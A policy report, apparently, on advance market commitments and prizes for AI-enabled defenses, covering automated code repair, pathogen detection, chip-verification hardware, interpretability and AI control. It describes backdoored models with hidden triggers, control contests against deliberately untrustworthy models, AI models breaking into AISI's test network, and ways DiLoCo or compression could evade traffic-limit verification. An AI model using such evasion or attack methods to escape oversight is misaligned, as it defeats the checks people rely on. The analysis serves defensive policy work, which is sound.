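1. Private customers would not buy enough of it anyway. The pneumococcal fund did little to speed up research because companies were already developing the vaccine.
2. The buyer can describe the result it wants before the product exists. VaxGen signed its contract seven months before the FDA explained what evidence it would generally want for emergency use.
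3. Somebody can check whether the product achieves that result. Tecovirimat won approval on animal evidence, and four later trials found no benefit for people with mpox.
4. The product is close enough to completion that a supplier can finance the rest of the work. VaxGen's vaccine was not.

If a defense fails the first test, the buyer mostly pays for things that firms would have bought without the commitment. If it fails the second or third, the supplier doesn't know what will earn the payment, or the buyer doesn't know whether to make it. Failing the fourth is less serious, because push funding can bring a product closer to completion before anyone promises to buy it.

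In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney gives similar conditions for a good prize and adds that nobody should be able to predict the winner. A funder that already knows who can do the job can pay them directly.

### Attacks on software have already begun

Attackers exploit software flaws every day, so companies already buy tools to find those flaws. A promise to buy another security product for banks would probably change little. The funding gap is in open-source software, which anyone can use without paying. IFP cites an estimate that startups would spend 3.5 times as much on software if open-source software did not exist, but the volunteers who maintain much of it have little money for security.

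AI systems can now repair some of this code automatically. An older method, fuzzing, feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. A cyber reasoning system adds AI models that read the code, guess where a flaw might be and write an input to trigger it. A crash proves the flaw is real. The system then writes a patch, rebuilds the program, and checks that the same input no longer crashes it and that the program still passes its ordinary tests.

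Software maintainers need patches more than they need reports of flaws. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim et al., 2026) reports that the curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for bug reports after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. The maintainers of FFmpeg, a video program, criticized Google for reporting real flaws without fixing them. A commitment to pay for every reported flaw would make this problem worse.

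A more ambitious approach is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. IFP notes that the proof for one small operating-system core, seL4, took five years. If AI made such proofs easy to produce, a buyer could check them by computer, but the check wouldn't catch anything missing from the specification.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

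There has already been a large prize for automated code repair. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. Forty-two teams entered. The seven best in the August 2024 semifinal won $2 million each, according to DARPA (2024). A year later, the top three finalists won another $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

DARPA puts the total at more than $29 million. Nearly half of that went to the semifinal winners, who then had another year to improve their systems. Paying teams partway through resembles BioShield's milestone payments and helps teams that can't finance years of work.

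In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the final from the organizers' database and the teams' code. Each system ran for about 143 hours, with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for AI models. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, notes that the rules prohibited human help. The organizers had planted 63 flaws in copies of real open-source programs and weighted each kind of answer by how much developer time it would save or waste.

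| What the system submitted | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers a flaw | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that fixes it | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether another tool's warning is genuine | 0.5 to 1 |
| A report linking findings about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

A last-minute answer earned half as much as an immediate one. Wrong answers also lowered a team's score, but only slightly unless they were common. A team that was right 90 percent of the time lost almost nothing, while one that was right 40 percent of the time lost 13 percent of its score.

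In the final, the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), up from 37 and 25 percent in the semifinal, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Early reports of the final give lower percentages because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws. The average task cost about $152, which presumably excludes the teams' salaries.

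AI seems to have made a real difference. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on the same programs and found 34 of the planted flaws. Six of the seven competing systems each found between 7 and 16 that fuzzing had missed.

But the ranking depended heavily on which systems kept running. One program, Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably severely impaired two of the leading systems. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a team reliably using standard techniques would have finished in the top three. Rewarding reliability is reasonable, since defenders need tools that work every day, but it makes the scores poor evidence of whose methods were best.

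### How many real flaws did it find?

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues count 25, of which the teams patched 12. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that engineers reproduced 27 issues, some of which were not security problems. For example, the developers of Apache POI, which reads office documents, warn users to expect any kind of error, so they don't regard an error as a flaw.

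A commitment that paid for each flaw would need someone to settle these disputes. Woeste works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which arranged for outside engineers to confirm each finding before telling the maintainers. That work is slow, but it protects maintainers from false reports.

People also have to check the patches. Zhang and colleagues tested two general repair tools on the planted flaws, and experts rejected 38 percent of one tool's patches and 46 percent of the other's, even though those patches had passed every automatic check. Some of the patches stopped a crash without fixing its cause. The more accurate competition systems did better, but experts still rejected 16 to 21 percent of patches from the top two teams. Automated repair therefore passes the verification test only if the funder pays for human reviewers.

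### What happened to the winning systems?

DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open-source software, and the winning team's paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025), says that finalists also received support for commercialization. But in March 2026, Chin and colleagues found that all seven systems remained "largely unusable outside their original teams." The teams had built them for the competition's cloud, which no longer existed. Atlantis, the winning system, had needed more than 20 virtual machines on that cloud. The teams had also built each system as a single block, so it was hard to combine one team's flaw-finder with another's patch-writer.

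This was somewhat too harsh, since four of the teams had released a version or instructions for running their system locally. Chin and colleagues were also presenting their own remedy, a framework called OSS-CRS that lets people run and combine the systems on ordinary computers. They moved Atlantis into it and found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them severe, in eight projects. Diecks (2026) announced in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, took in the framework in April 2026.

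Woeste gives later results for three teams:

| Team | Flaws found since the competition | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain | 62 in 26 projects | Maintainers confirmed 43 and fixed 36 |
| Team Atlanta, using OSS-CRS | 25 in 16 projects | Maintainers fixed 9 and confirmed 8 more |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 12 in the Linux kernel and related components, 10 elsewhere | Not given |

These results are useful because they show that the systems can find flaws that weren't planted. However, the teams that built the systems were still running them, and the numbers don't show how many maintainers have adopted one themselves.

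DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million, about a twentieth of the main prize money, for fitting the technology into real software. The main prizes rewarded performance in the competition and gave teams little reason to make their systems easy for others to install. The pneumococcal fund avoided this problem by paying its subsidy only when countries ordered the vaccine. A funder could similarly pay for software patches only when maintainers accept them.

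### Detecting and treating a new pathogen

The main danger from engineered viruses, unlike that from software flaws, is still in the future. Using AI to monitor genetic material in wastewater or patient samples could help health officials respond to outbreaks sooner. If infections double every four days, detecting an outbreak 12 days earlier means responding when there are one-eighth as many infections.

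Public health agencies are the natural customers for outbreak detection, but they may underpay because an early warning also helps other countries. A buyer could specify how rare a pathogen the system must detect, how quickly, and how many false alarms it may raise. Outbreak detection is weakest on the fourth test. IFP's *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of proposed AI projects, includes a plan to generate the data that AI needs to detect new outbreaks reliably, so a supplier would still have to produce much of that data. A funder could pay for the data first and then commit to buying the detection service. That commitment would be more like reserving capacity than ordering doses, because the system has to run every day, even when there is no outbreak.

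AI-designed antivirals that work against whole families of viruses would take longer to develop. An AI model can propose molecules likely to block a part that related viruses share, but chemists still have to make them, and the best must go through animal studies and human trials. Governments might stockpile such a drug and could test it against known viruses, as SPRIND suggests, but it fails the fourth test because so much costly work remains.

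The invented drug from the first section illustrates how much AI could help. It costs $100 million to develop and succeeds with probability 0.4, so the company needs a guarantee of $250 million. If AI saved $15 million of the cost of finding a compound, the guarantee would fall to $212.5 million. If AI instead found better compounds and raised the chance of success to 0.5, the guarantee would fall to $200 million. With both improvements, it would fall to $170 million. The government would still need to offer a large guarantee, and it has no reason to restrict it to drugs that AI designed.

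### Proving how AI chips are used

Two countries might agree to stop training more powerful AI systems while continuing to run the ones they have. Each would need a way to check that the other was complying. Counting chips is not enough, because the same chips can be used to train and run models. One idea is a device that limits how much data chips can exchange, since training a large model requires far more communication between chips than running one.

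Delaney considers this kind of technology the most promising target for a prize. The AI Futures Project, a research group, has argued for refitting data centers so that they can only run models. Delaney suggests an advance market commitment for a set number of the devices needed, or a prize for a prototype that meets stated cost and quality requirements. He reasons that people are already confident the devices would be useful, and that engineers can describe them in great technical detail.

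Almost nobody would buy such a device today, because it restricts the owner's chips. Other security hardware also lacks buyers, though the problem is less extreme. IFP argues that AI companies are racing each other, so a company that spends enough to keep out the best state-backed hackers risks falling behind. In 2025, IFP proposed a DARPA prize for chip enclosures that resist tampering without significantly slowing the chips. Customers might want these enclosures to protect their secrets, even if they wouldn't want a device that reports on them.

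Verification hardware passes the first two tests well. It has a reasonable way to meet the third, since a buyer could hire experts to attack a prototype. It is unclear whether it passes the fourth. IFP wrote in 2025 that the protected-computing features on the latest Nvidia chips covered a rack of servers but were not yet robust enough for a whole cluster.

The larger risk is that no government ever requires the devices and they sit unused, as a stockpiled smallpox drug would if smallpox never returned. But governments are unlikely to sign an agreement they can't check, so having the devices ready could make an agreement more likely. If a government did require the devices, data centers would have to buy them, and the commitment would matter mainly for getting the first ones designed and built.

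### Looking inside a model

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside an AI model to work out how it reaches its answers. A good tool might, for example, reveal that someone had trained a model to misbehave when given a secret phrase. IFP has proposed a "grand challenge" for interpretability, with tiered prizes, advance market commitments and specifications written by defense and intelligence agencies. It argues that private companies concentrate on commercial uses and neglect this work.

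The result on the first test is mixed, because AI companies do some of this research themselves and would benefit from better tools. The second test is the main obstacle, because nobody can yet say precisely what it would mean to understand a whole model. A narrow task, however, can be defined very clearly. Delaney mentions a $50,000 competition by the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to find the hidden trigger in a model they had altered. The organizers knew the answer, so they could easily judge the entries.

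Even a clear task can become outdated. Delaney warns that the field may change direction so fast that a prize for a particular method would be much less relevant a year later. His example is sparse autoencoders, a once-popular technique for separating a model's internal activity into recognizable concepts that researchers now favor less. It would be safer to specify the result and leave the method open.

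Some advocates want an advance market commitment for a wider set of products, including interpretability tools, outside audits of AI models, and secure computing clusters. Donors would subsidize AI companies' purchases much as the pneumococcal fund subsidized vaccines. But while a health ministry that pays part of the price of a vaccine wants one that works, an AI company that pays for an audit may prefer an auditor who finds nothing wrong. Letting the customer choose would therefore be a weaker safeguard, and donors would also need independent judges.

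### Could anyone buy a solution to alignment?

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, even when the systems are capable enough to deceive or resist the people in charge. AI companies want models that follow instructions, which creates some private demand for progress. Delaney doubts anyone can specify a solution, or even part of one, in enough detail for a technical prize. He considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars that would pay out only if a diverse panel of safety researchers agreed, with great certainty, that the problem was solved. He also doubts this is the best approach, because progress will probably come in many small steps.

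A general solution to alignment fails the second, third and fourth tests. A mistaken payment could also do more harm here than in medicine. Paying for a useless vaccine wastes the donors' money, but a panel that wrongly declared alignment solved might persuade companies to give dangerous systems more freedom.

AI control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to misbehave, is easier to specify. Delaney's example is a supervisor built from a weak model. To win, the supervisor would have to stay within a fixed computing budget and catch a minimum share of the harmful actions of a stronger model that researchers had deliberately made untrustworthy. A contest could score this automatically, though a supervisor's success against one deliberately untrustworthy model is limited evidence that it would work against others.

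Some researchers doubt that prizes would help with many safety problems. If a problem has no reliable measure of progress, work on it is hard to judge. If it has one, AI systems may already be able to work on it by trying many approaches and keeping whatever improves the score, so a prize would add little. The best reply is that some problems have a clear finish but no good measure of progress towards it. For example, a computer can check a finished proof that a program is secure, but there is no obvious way to score a half-finished one. It is unclear how long people will be needed for such problems. If AI systems learn to solve them cheaply, a large prize announced today would overpay.

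Some supporters of pull funding would spend a few million dollars on design before committing billions. They would invite proposals for outcomes worth buying, ask safety researchers to value each one, and have lawyers and economists work out which could support a contract. This would be slower than announcing a prize immediately, but much cheaper than paying for the wrong outcome.

Delaney also gives a financial reason for prizes. If a donor's investments are growing quickly enough, paying a prize later could be worth more than twice as much as making a grant now. A reader's comment on his essay points out that this saves money only if the donor expects higher returns than the contestants do. If everyone can double their money in a year, a contestant values £2 million next year no more than £1 million today, and will want a prize twice as large.

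### How do the candidates compare?

| Candidate | Main buyers today | Too little private demand? | Can a buyer specify it? | Can a buyer verify it? | Close enough to finish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated repair of open-source code | Software companies, mainly for their own products | Yes, for volunteer projects | Yes | Yes, with human reviewers | Yes |
| Early pathogen detection | Public health agencies | Yes | Yes | Partly | Only after more data collection |
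| AI-designed broad-spectrum antivirals | Government stockpiles, if a drug existed | Yes | Yes | Partly, using known viruses | No |
| Hardware that verifies how AI chips are used | Almost nobody | Yes | Yes | Probably | Uncertain |
| Interpretability tools | AI companies, often by doing the research themselves | Partly | Only for narrow tasks | Only for narrow tasks | Some narrow tools |
| A general solution to alignment | AI companies fund research | Partly | No | No | No |

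Automated code repair is the most ready for a purchase commitment, but verification hardware needs one most. A commitment for code repair would probably get results within a year or two, though some of them would have come anyway as AI tools became cheaper. Verification hardware is riskier, but if it succeeded, much more of the success would be due to the commitment.

### What do existing programs pay for?

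Governments and AI companies already fund AI-enabled defense, but mostly without committing to buy it in advance. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak give defenders access to AI models with strong cyber abilities, so they can find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. This access is closer to push funding than to a purchase commitment, because it doesn't depend on a verified result.

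The United Kingdom has gone further toward a purchase commitment, but for a different product. In June 2026, the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* set out a £150 million advance market commitment for chips that run AI models. The chips must outperform the best existing hardware, and would go into public computing facilities for researchers and startups. The same plan includes £18 million for research on hardware security. That research is much closer to the devices Delaney wants, but the money is push funding.

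A separate British program could pay for some defenses. The UK government has opened the first competitions in a £100 million procurement scheme for AI startups. The scheme's aims include stronger cyber and national security and better health services. Sovereign AI, the government body behind the scheme, says the scheme will help companies develop new products for public agencies and gain an early customer.

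| Program | What it pays for | Type of support |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge | Winning a contest to find and repair software flaws | Prize |
| Project Glasswing and Daybreak | Defenders' access to powerful AI models | Help in kind |
| UK chip commitment | Faster chips for running AI models | Advance market commitment |
| UK hardware security program | Research on secure AI hardware | Push funding |
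| UK procurement scheme for startups | New AI products for public agencies, possibly including defenses | Development contracts with an early customer |

None of these programs, as described publicly, promises to buy an AI-enabled defense from any supplier that meets a published specification. The British chip commitment has the right form, and it passes three of the tests easily, since engineers can measure a chip's speed and several companies are already building suitable designs. It does less well on the test of private demand, because many companies would like faster chips and two of the startups that the government names, Fractile and Olix, have raised more than £320 million between them. The commitment may help British firms win more of that market, but makers of verification devices have no such market.

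## How can a buyer specify and test a defense against an unseen, fast-changing threat?

Nineteen years passed between HHS's first order for an anthrax vaccine that worked in fewer doses and the FDA's approval of one. The vaccine was still worth having because anthrax had barely changed. An AI-enabled defense that arrived so late would probably be useless, because new AI models may give attackers new abilities several times between when a contract is signed and when the defense is delivered. Attackers can also study a defense and look for a way around it.

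### How fast is the threat changing?

The best measurements concern attacks on software. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives AI models hacking tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then calculates the length of task that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, then revised the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Two models that AISI tested later, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well ahead of both trends.

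Over four years, the length would grow 64-fold if it doubled every 8 months, and almost 1,200-fold if it doubled every 4.7 months. Neither trend is likely to be a reliable guide that far ahead, but the gap between them shows how little a buyer can know today about the attackers a product will face by then.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a similar pace with its own set of 291 tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the firm's estimate of a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. Both groups limit how much text a model can read and write while working on a task, which probably makes the models look weaker than they are. When Lyptus raised its limit fivefold, the length of the tasks that one model could complete half the time grew from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours.

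AISI's analysis is also limited because it includes only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has timed few people on them. The two newest models in the analysis completed nearly all six tasks, so AISI can't tell how much further their abilities extend. The tasks also cover only some of the skills a real attack requires.

A buyer also needs to know how soon dangerous abilities will spread. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can monitor users and block some attacks, but anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it in private. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI describes this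 gap as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models before attackers have unrestricted access to anything similar.

The latest advances may take longer to spread. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a newer open-weight model did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at turning software flaws into working attacks. But even ten months is short compared with the time governments take to buy things. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the British defense ministry used to take an average of 6.5 years to award a contract worth more than £20 million. In April 2026 the ministry introduced a three-month route for buying software and AI.

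Tests go out of date quickly too. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations, and the hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, and its builders did not plant a way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

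On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken in on every run they completed. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. British officials say open-weight models may have comparable abilities in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*.

There is less evidence on how fast biological threats change, but they can also make a specification outdated. Companies that make DNA to order have long compared customers' requests with databases of known pathogens and toxins. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how, in late 2025, researchers used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that most commercial screening programs missed the genetic sequences. A buyer who had asked in 2024 for software to detect everything on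 a fixed list could have received it and still been exposed a year later. The commission wants screening that adapts as threats change.

### What does a late delivery cost?

An invented example shows how quickly delay becomes expensive. Suppose a specification has a half-life of two years, meaning that the chance that a product built to it is still useful halves every two years. After t years, that chance is

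0.5^(t/2)

Suppose also that the product has the same costs and the same 0.4 chance of success as the hypothetical drug from the first section, so the company needs a guarantee of $250 million. If the buyer pays for every product that meets the original specification, it will sometimes pay for one that no longer helps. The last column of the table shows $250 million divided by the chance that the product is still useful.

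| Time from specification to delivery | Chance that the product is still useful | Average cost of each useful product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 71 percent | $354 million |
| 2 years | 50 percent | $500 million |
| 4 years | 25 percent | $1 billion |
| 8 years | 6 percent | $4 billion |

If delivery takes four years, the buyer pays an average of four times the guarantee for each useful product. If the buyer wrote the specification and then took 6.5 years to award the contract, the chance that the product would be useful would fall to about 11 percent before the supplier had started work. By contrast, if an anthrax specification had a half-life of 50 years, a vaccine delivered after eight years would have a 90 percent chance of being useful.

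The buyer could refuse to pay for an outdated product, but this wouldn't make a useful one cheaper. If delivery took four years, the company's chance of getting paid would fall from 0.4 to 0.1, so it would need a guarantee of $1 billion. This rule would give the company a strong reason to work quickly and make the product easy to update. But the company can't control how fast attackers improve, and its investors would probably want extra money for taking that risk.

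Nobody has measured the half-life of a real specification, and it must vary widely. A list of current attack methods might be out of date in months. Basic protections last much longer. When Zero Energy fell, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) mostly repeated old advice about updating software, protecting administrators' accounts and keeping backups. A specification may also suddenly become useless when a new model comes out, whereas the formula assumes a constant yearly risk.

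### What can a test establish?

A buyer can use a simulated network to stage attacks that would be too dangerous on a real one, and can compare the results of the same attack with and without the defense. But the simulation stands in for a real network, much as monkeys stand in for people under the FDA's Animal Rule. A defense that passes may work less well than hoped in real use, as tecovirimat did against mpox.

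Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several differences between Zero Energy and a real company's network. Zero Energy's computers had automatic protection, but no people were watching for intruders. AISI had switched off a group of Windows security features that worked badly inside the simulation. The network also had no real users and none of the cloud services that most organizations rely on. Haigh warned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. But he noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

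The buyer also needs to run enough attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 of its attempts. If a new defense stopped all 12, the buyer still couldn't rule out a 22 percent failure rate with much confidence, because a defense that fails that often would get a perfect score in about one in 20 tests of 12 attempts. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent, the buyer would need 299 attempts without a break-in. At $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs, those attempts would cost about $50,000, a small fraction of a $250 million guarantee.

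However, repeating an attack can't show how the defense would do against a better attacker. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time it tried to break into the Zero Energy network. A buyer who had tested the network only with that model would have given it a perfect score, but GPT-6 Astra would then have broken in every time it finished a run.

A buyer can also hire independent experts to attack the product however they like, which may reveal weaknesses that the designers of a planned test would miss. In AISI's Zero Energy test, a wrongly configured router let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could skip the outer computers that AISI had expected them to break into first. AISI treated this as an error that made the test easier, but real networks contain similar errors, and a buyer wants to find them before an attacker does.

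If the attackers fail, the buyer learns only that they could not succeed with the time, money and tools they had. AISI pointed out that its models might have done better with bigger budgets, better software or a person guiding them. A contract should therefore state what resources the attackers will have, including which AI models. It should also let the buyer choose and pay the attackers, so they have no reason to go easy on the supplier.

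A formal proof doesn't weaken as attackers get better. If a computer has checked a proof that a program never reveals a secret key, a cleverer attacker can't find an input that makes the program reveal it. A buyer could therefore promise money for a proof many years ahead with less fear that the result would be out of date. Delaney notes that in mathematics checking an answer is often far easier than finding one, which minimizes disputes over payment.

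But a proof depends on its assumptions, for example that the chip running the program works as its maker describes. An attacker might still exploit a fault in the chip or trick an employee into handing over a password. No one can prove that a wastewater monitoring system will detect the next pandemic, because detection depends on biology and human behavior as well as on the program.

### When suppliers build to the test

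A supplier that knows the test can aim to pass it without solving the buyer's problem. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve it for its own sake. Delaney warns that a large prize with badly chosen winning conditions will have this effect.

A buyer can guard against inflated scores by keeping the test questions secret. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used public test of whether AI systems can repair real software. The audit found that some of the problems were in the training data of leading models, so a high score might partly reflect memorization.

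The audit also examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4 percent of them had checks that rejected correct solutions, which is about 82 problems, or roughly a sixth of the 500 in the full test. If a contract had required a score of 90 percent, a supplier could have repaired every program correctly and still been refused payment, while one whose model remembered the expected answers might have passed.

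Secrecy would have helped with the memorized answers, but it would have made the faulty checks harder to find, because suppliers can't complain about a bad question they have never seen. A buyer that uses hidden questions therefore needs an independent auditor to check them and a way for suppliers to appeal. It also has to limit the number of attempts and keep writing new questions, because a supplier that can submit many versions of its product will learn which changes raise its score.

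Expert juries can refuse a product that meets the written rules but is useless. But as Delaney points out, contestants may try to impress the judges instead of doing the best work. A jury also makes it harder for suppliers to predict what will earn the money.

XPRIZE, a foundation that runs large innovation contests, combines measured targets with expert judgment. In the semifinal of its current water contest, each team must desalinate 100,000 liters a day for a month. Teams that succeed win $2 million and go on to a final, in which they must produce a million liters a day for a year. The winner will be the team that does this most sustainably at the lowest total cost. Critics ask how the judges will weigh one environmental goal against another, but 143 teams qualified despite this uncertainty.

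According to the same critics, XPRIZE imposed new rules halfway through an earlier contest, and many competitors dropped out. Several finalists then met the objective criteria but failed the subjective part of the judging, so XPRIZE awarded no grand prize. Even if the judges had good reasons, a company considering a later contest will remember that meeting the published targets was not enough.

If the company selling the invented product sees a one-in-five chance that a jury will reject it after it passes every measured test, the company needs a guarantee of $312.5 million instead of $250 million. The jury justifies this larger guarantee only if it stops the buyer from paying for enough useless products. The guarantee could be smaller if the judges had to publish their grounds for refusal before the work began and justify any refusal on those grounds.

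### Can the specification change after signing?

The most direct way for a buyer to deal with an aging specification is to revise it on fixed dates. Suppose the hypothetical product takes four years to develop and the buyer updates the specification once, after two years. If the company can adapt to the change, the specification will be two years old at delivery instead of four, and the chance that the product is useful rises from 25 to 50 percent.

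The revision forces the company to redo some of its work, which might raise its development costs from $100 million to $130 million. The company might also find that its product can't meet the new specification, or suspect that the buyer will use the revision to get out of the deal. The table shows how the result depends on the company's chance of still qualifying, assuming that the product works.

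| Chance of still qualifying after the revision | Guarantee the company needs | Average cost of each useful product |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | $250 million | $1 billion |
| 90 percent | $361 million | $722 million |
| 80 percent | $406 million | $813 million |
| 65 percent | $500 million | $1 billion |
| 50 percent | $650 million | $1.3 billion |

In this example, revising the requirements saves money only if the company still has more than a 65 percent chance of qualifying. A buyer that can rewrite its requirements at will could easily push the chance below that. VaxGen had to pay for extra studies out of a fixed price after the FDA explained what it wanted, and few companies would knowingly accept such terms.

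The buyer can limit the damage by letting an independent committee make the revisions and by paying for the extra work they require. The pneumococcal fund used such a committee to judge the vaccines. The buyer could also promise a reduced price for a product that meets only the old version. The supplier would then be sure of some income, but the buyer would sometimes pay for a product it no longer wanted.

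A specification could also become stricter automatically. For example, a contract might require a defense to stop the strongest AI attacker that AISI had tested in the six months before delivery. The buyer couldn't manipulate this rule as easily as a revision it wrote itself. But the supplier would have to set a price without knowing how strong that attacker would be, and a single new model could make a nearly finished product fail the specification.

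### Should the buyer pay for a product or a service?

AI-enabled defenses also need monitoring and retesting after delivery. CSIS explains that an AI system's accuracy can fall as the data it receives changes or as adversaries adapt, so a system that tested well may fail six months later. Britain's defense ministry already requires its staff to monitor AI systems in use, but CSIS finds that the requirement has not yet led to concrete contract terms. CSIS recommends making the ministry's trial facility for testing AI permanent and using results from the field to trigger a new evaluation.

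A buyer could pay a yearly fee only while the defense passes up-to-date tests. This would give the supplier a reason to keep improving its product, whereas a company paid in full on delivery has little reason to. For a defense against rare events, the buyer would have to create the tests itself. For instance, it might add harmless genetic sequences to wastewater samples without warning and measure how soon the supplier reported them.

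This arrangement is expensive to run because someone must keep writing new tests throughout the contract. The supplier also waits longer for its money than it would if paid on delivery, and even payment on delivery came too late for some of BioShield's small companies. An initial payment on delivery would help, and the yearly fees would then cover updates.

The buyer may also become dependent on the supplier. CSIS notes that standard British defense contracts do not cover training data or model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. Without rights to these, a buyer could find it hard to hire another company to update the system, and the supplier could raise its price, as a sole vaccine maker can. A supplier that has to hand over its data and weights will want more money upfront.

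Alternatively, the buyer can pay for a general ability to respond without specifying the exact threat. A company might keep engineers, computers and AI systems ready to repair, within 24 hours, any serious flaw in the open-source programs on an agreed list. The specification would describe the speed and quality of the response, and it should stay relevant longer than a list of attacks would. Britain's influenza agreements worked in a similar way.

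The buyer has to pay for this readiness even in years when no threat appears, and can test the service only with threats that somebody has already thought of. Unannounced drills would at least show whether the staff and equipment were ready, which HHS failed to determine for Emergent's plant in Baltimore. A general system for finding software flaws could also help attackers if it leaked, so the buyer would have to pay to secure it.

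Reserved capacity works better against an outbreak that spreads over weeks than against an attack on a network. The NCSC now advises organizations to deal with software flaws within hours, not days. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical break-in took about 15 hours, so a team that promised a repair in 24 hours would have been too late to stop it. A buyer would also need defenses that were already running when the attack began.

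## What would a purchase commitment for AI-enabled defense look like, and who would pay?

Delaney wants a funder to promise to buy devices that let a data center run AI models but not train new ones. These devices make a good subject for a sample contract, but the main difficulty is finding customers.

### Why would anybody buy one?

Governments could create the demand by agreeing to limit AI training and requiring the devices as proof of compliance, but no such agreement exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, acknowledges that the political will for one is missing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, finds that within a few years countries could probably verify what data centers do, but only if someone makes a serious effort to build and install the hardware. Suppliers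 are therefore waiting for governments to require the devices, which governments can't do until someone makes them.

Private demand won't fill the gap. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, an appeal for recruits, suggests that AI companies could use verification devices to prove they are running their models faithfully. But a device that only limits traffic couldn't do this, because it can't tell one model from another. The field is also tiny; a workshop initiated by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, drew about 40 people.

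### How would the device work?

Developers usually train a large model by running many copies of it on separate groups of chips. After each step, the copies exchange corrections so that they all learn the same thing. Copies answering users' questions don't need to communicate with each other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore proposes dividing a data center into pods, small groups of chips with fast internal connections and very slow connections to everything outside.

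Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tried the idea on two computers with two AI chips each. Training sent about 1 gigabyte a second between the computers, while answering questions averaged about 10 kilobytes a second, 100,000 times less. They then tried to cheat with DiLoCo, a training method in which copies of the model exchange corrections only once every 500 steps. This reduced the total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the remaining bursts were easy to spot.

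Their monitor was software running on the computers it was supposed to watch, so a dishonest owner could easily have falsified the readings. Purpose-built hardware could fix that. Kinds of training that need little communication would be harder to deal with. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model practices tasks and learns from the results, which mostly means running the model, so a traffic limit might not stop it.

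Their estimates also show how quickly a limit could become outdated. In their example, a model has 671 billion parameters, and each copy must normally exchange about 1.3 trillion bytes after every training step, which takes roughly ten seconds. Through a connection limited to 2 megabytes a second, one exchange would take almost eight days. With DiLoCo, the copies would exchange data only after every 500 steps, or about 83 minutes of work, so training would be about 135 times slower than normal. If a new method also compressed each exchange a hundredfold, training would be only 2.3 times slower than normal.

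### A sample contract

The prices, dates, quantities and probabilities in this contract are all invented.

| Term | What the parties agree |
|---|---|
| Fund | An independent trustee holds $200 million in cash |
| Top-up | The fund pays the supplier $5,000 for each unit a data center buys, enough for 40,000 units |
| Tail price | The data center pays at most $3,000 a unit, both before and after the fund runs out |
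| Judge | A committee of five engineers decides whether a device qualifies |
| Milestone payments | Up to two suppliers can each receive $20 million early, which the fund deducts from later payments |
| Revision date | The committee may update the specification once, 18 months after signing |
| Expiry | Suppliers have four years to qualify |
| If no agreement comes | The fund buys 20,000 units at $8,000 each for a reserve |

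The contract is open to any supplier whose device meets this specification:

1. The device carries all the traffic between a pod of up to 64 AI chips and everything outside it.
2. It limits that traffic to 2 megabytes a second in each direction.
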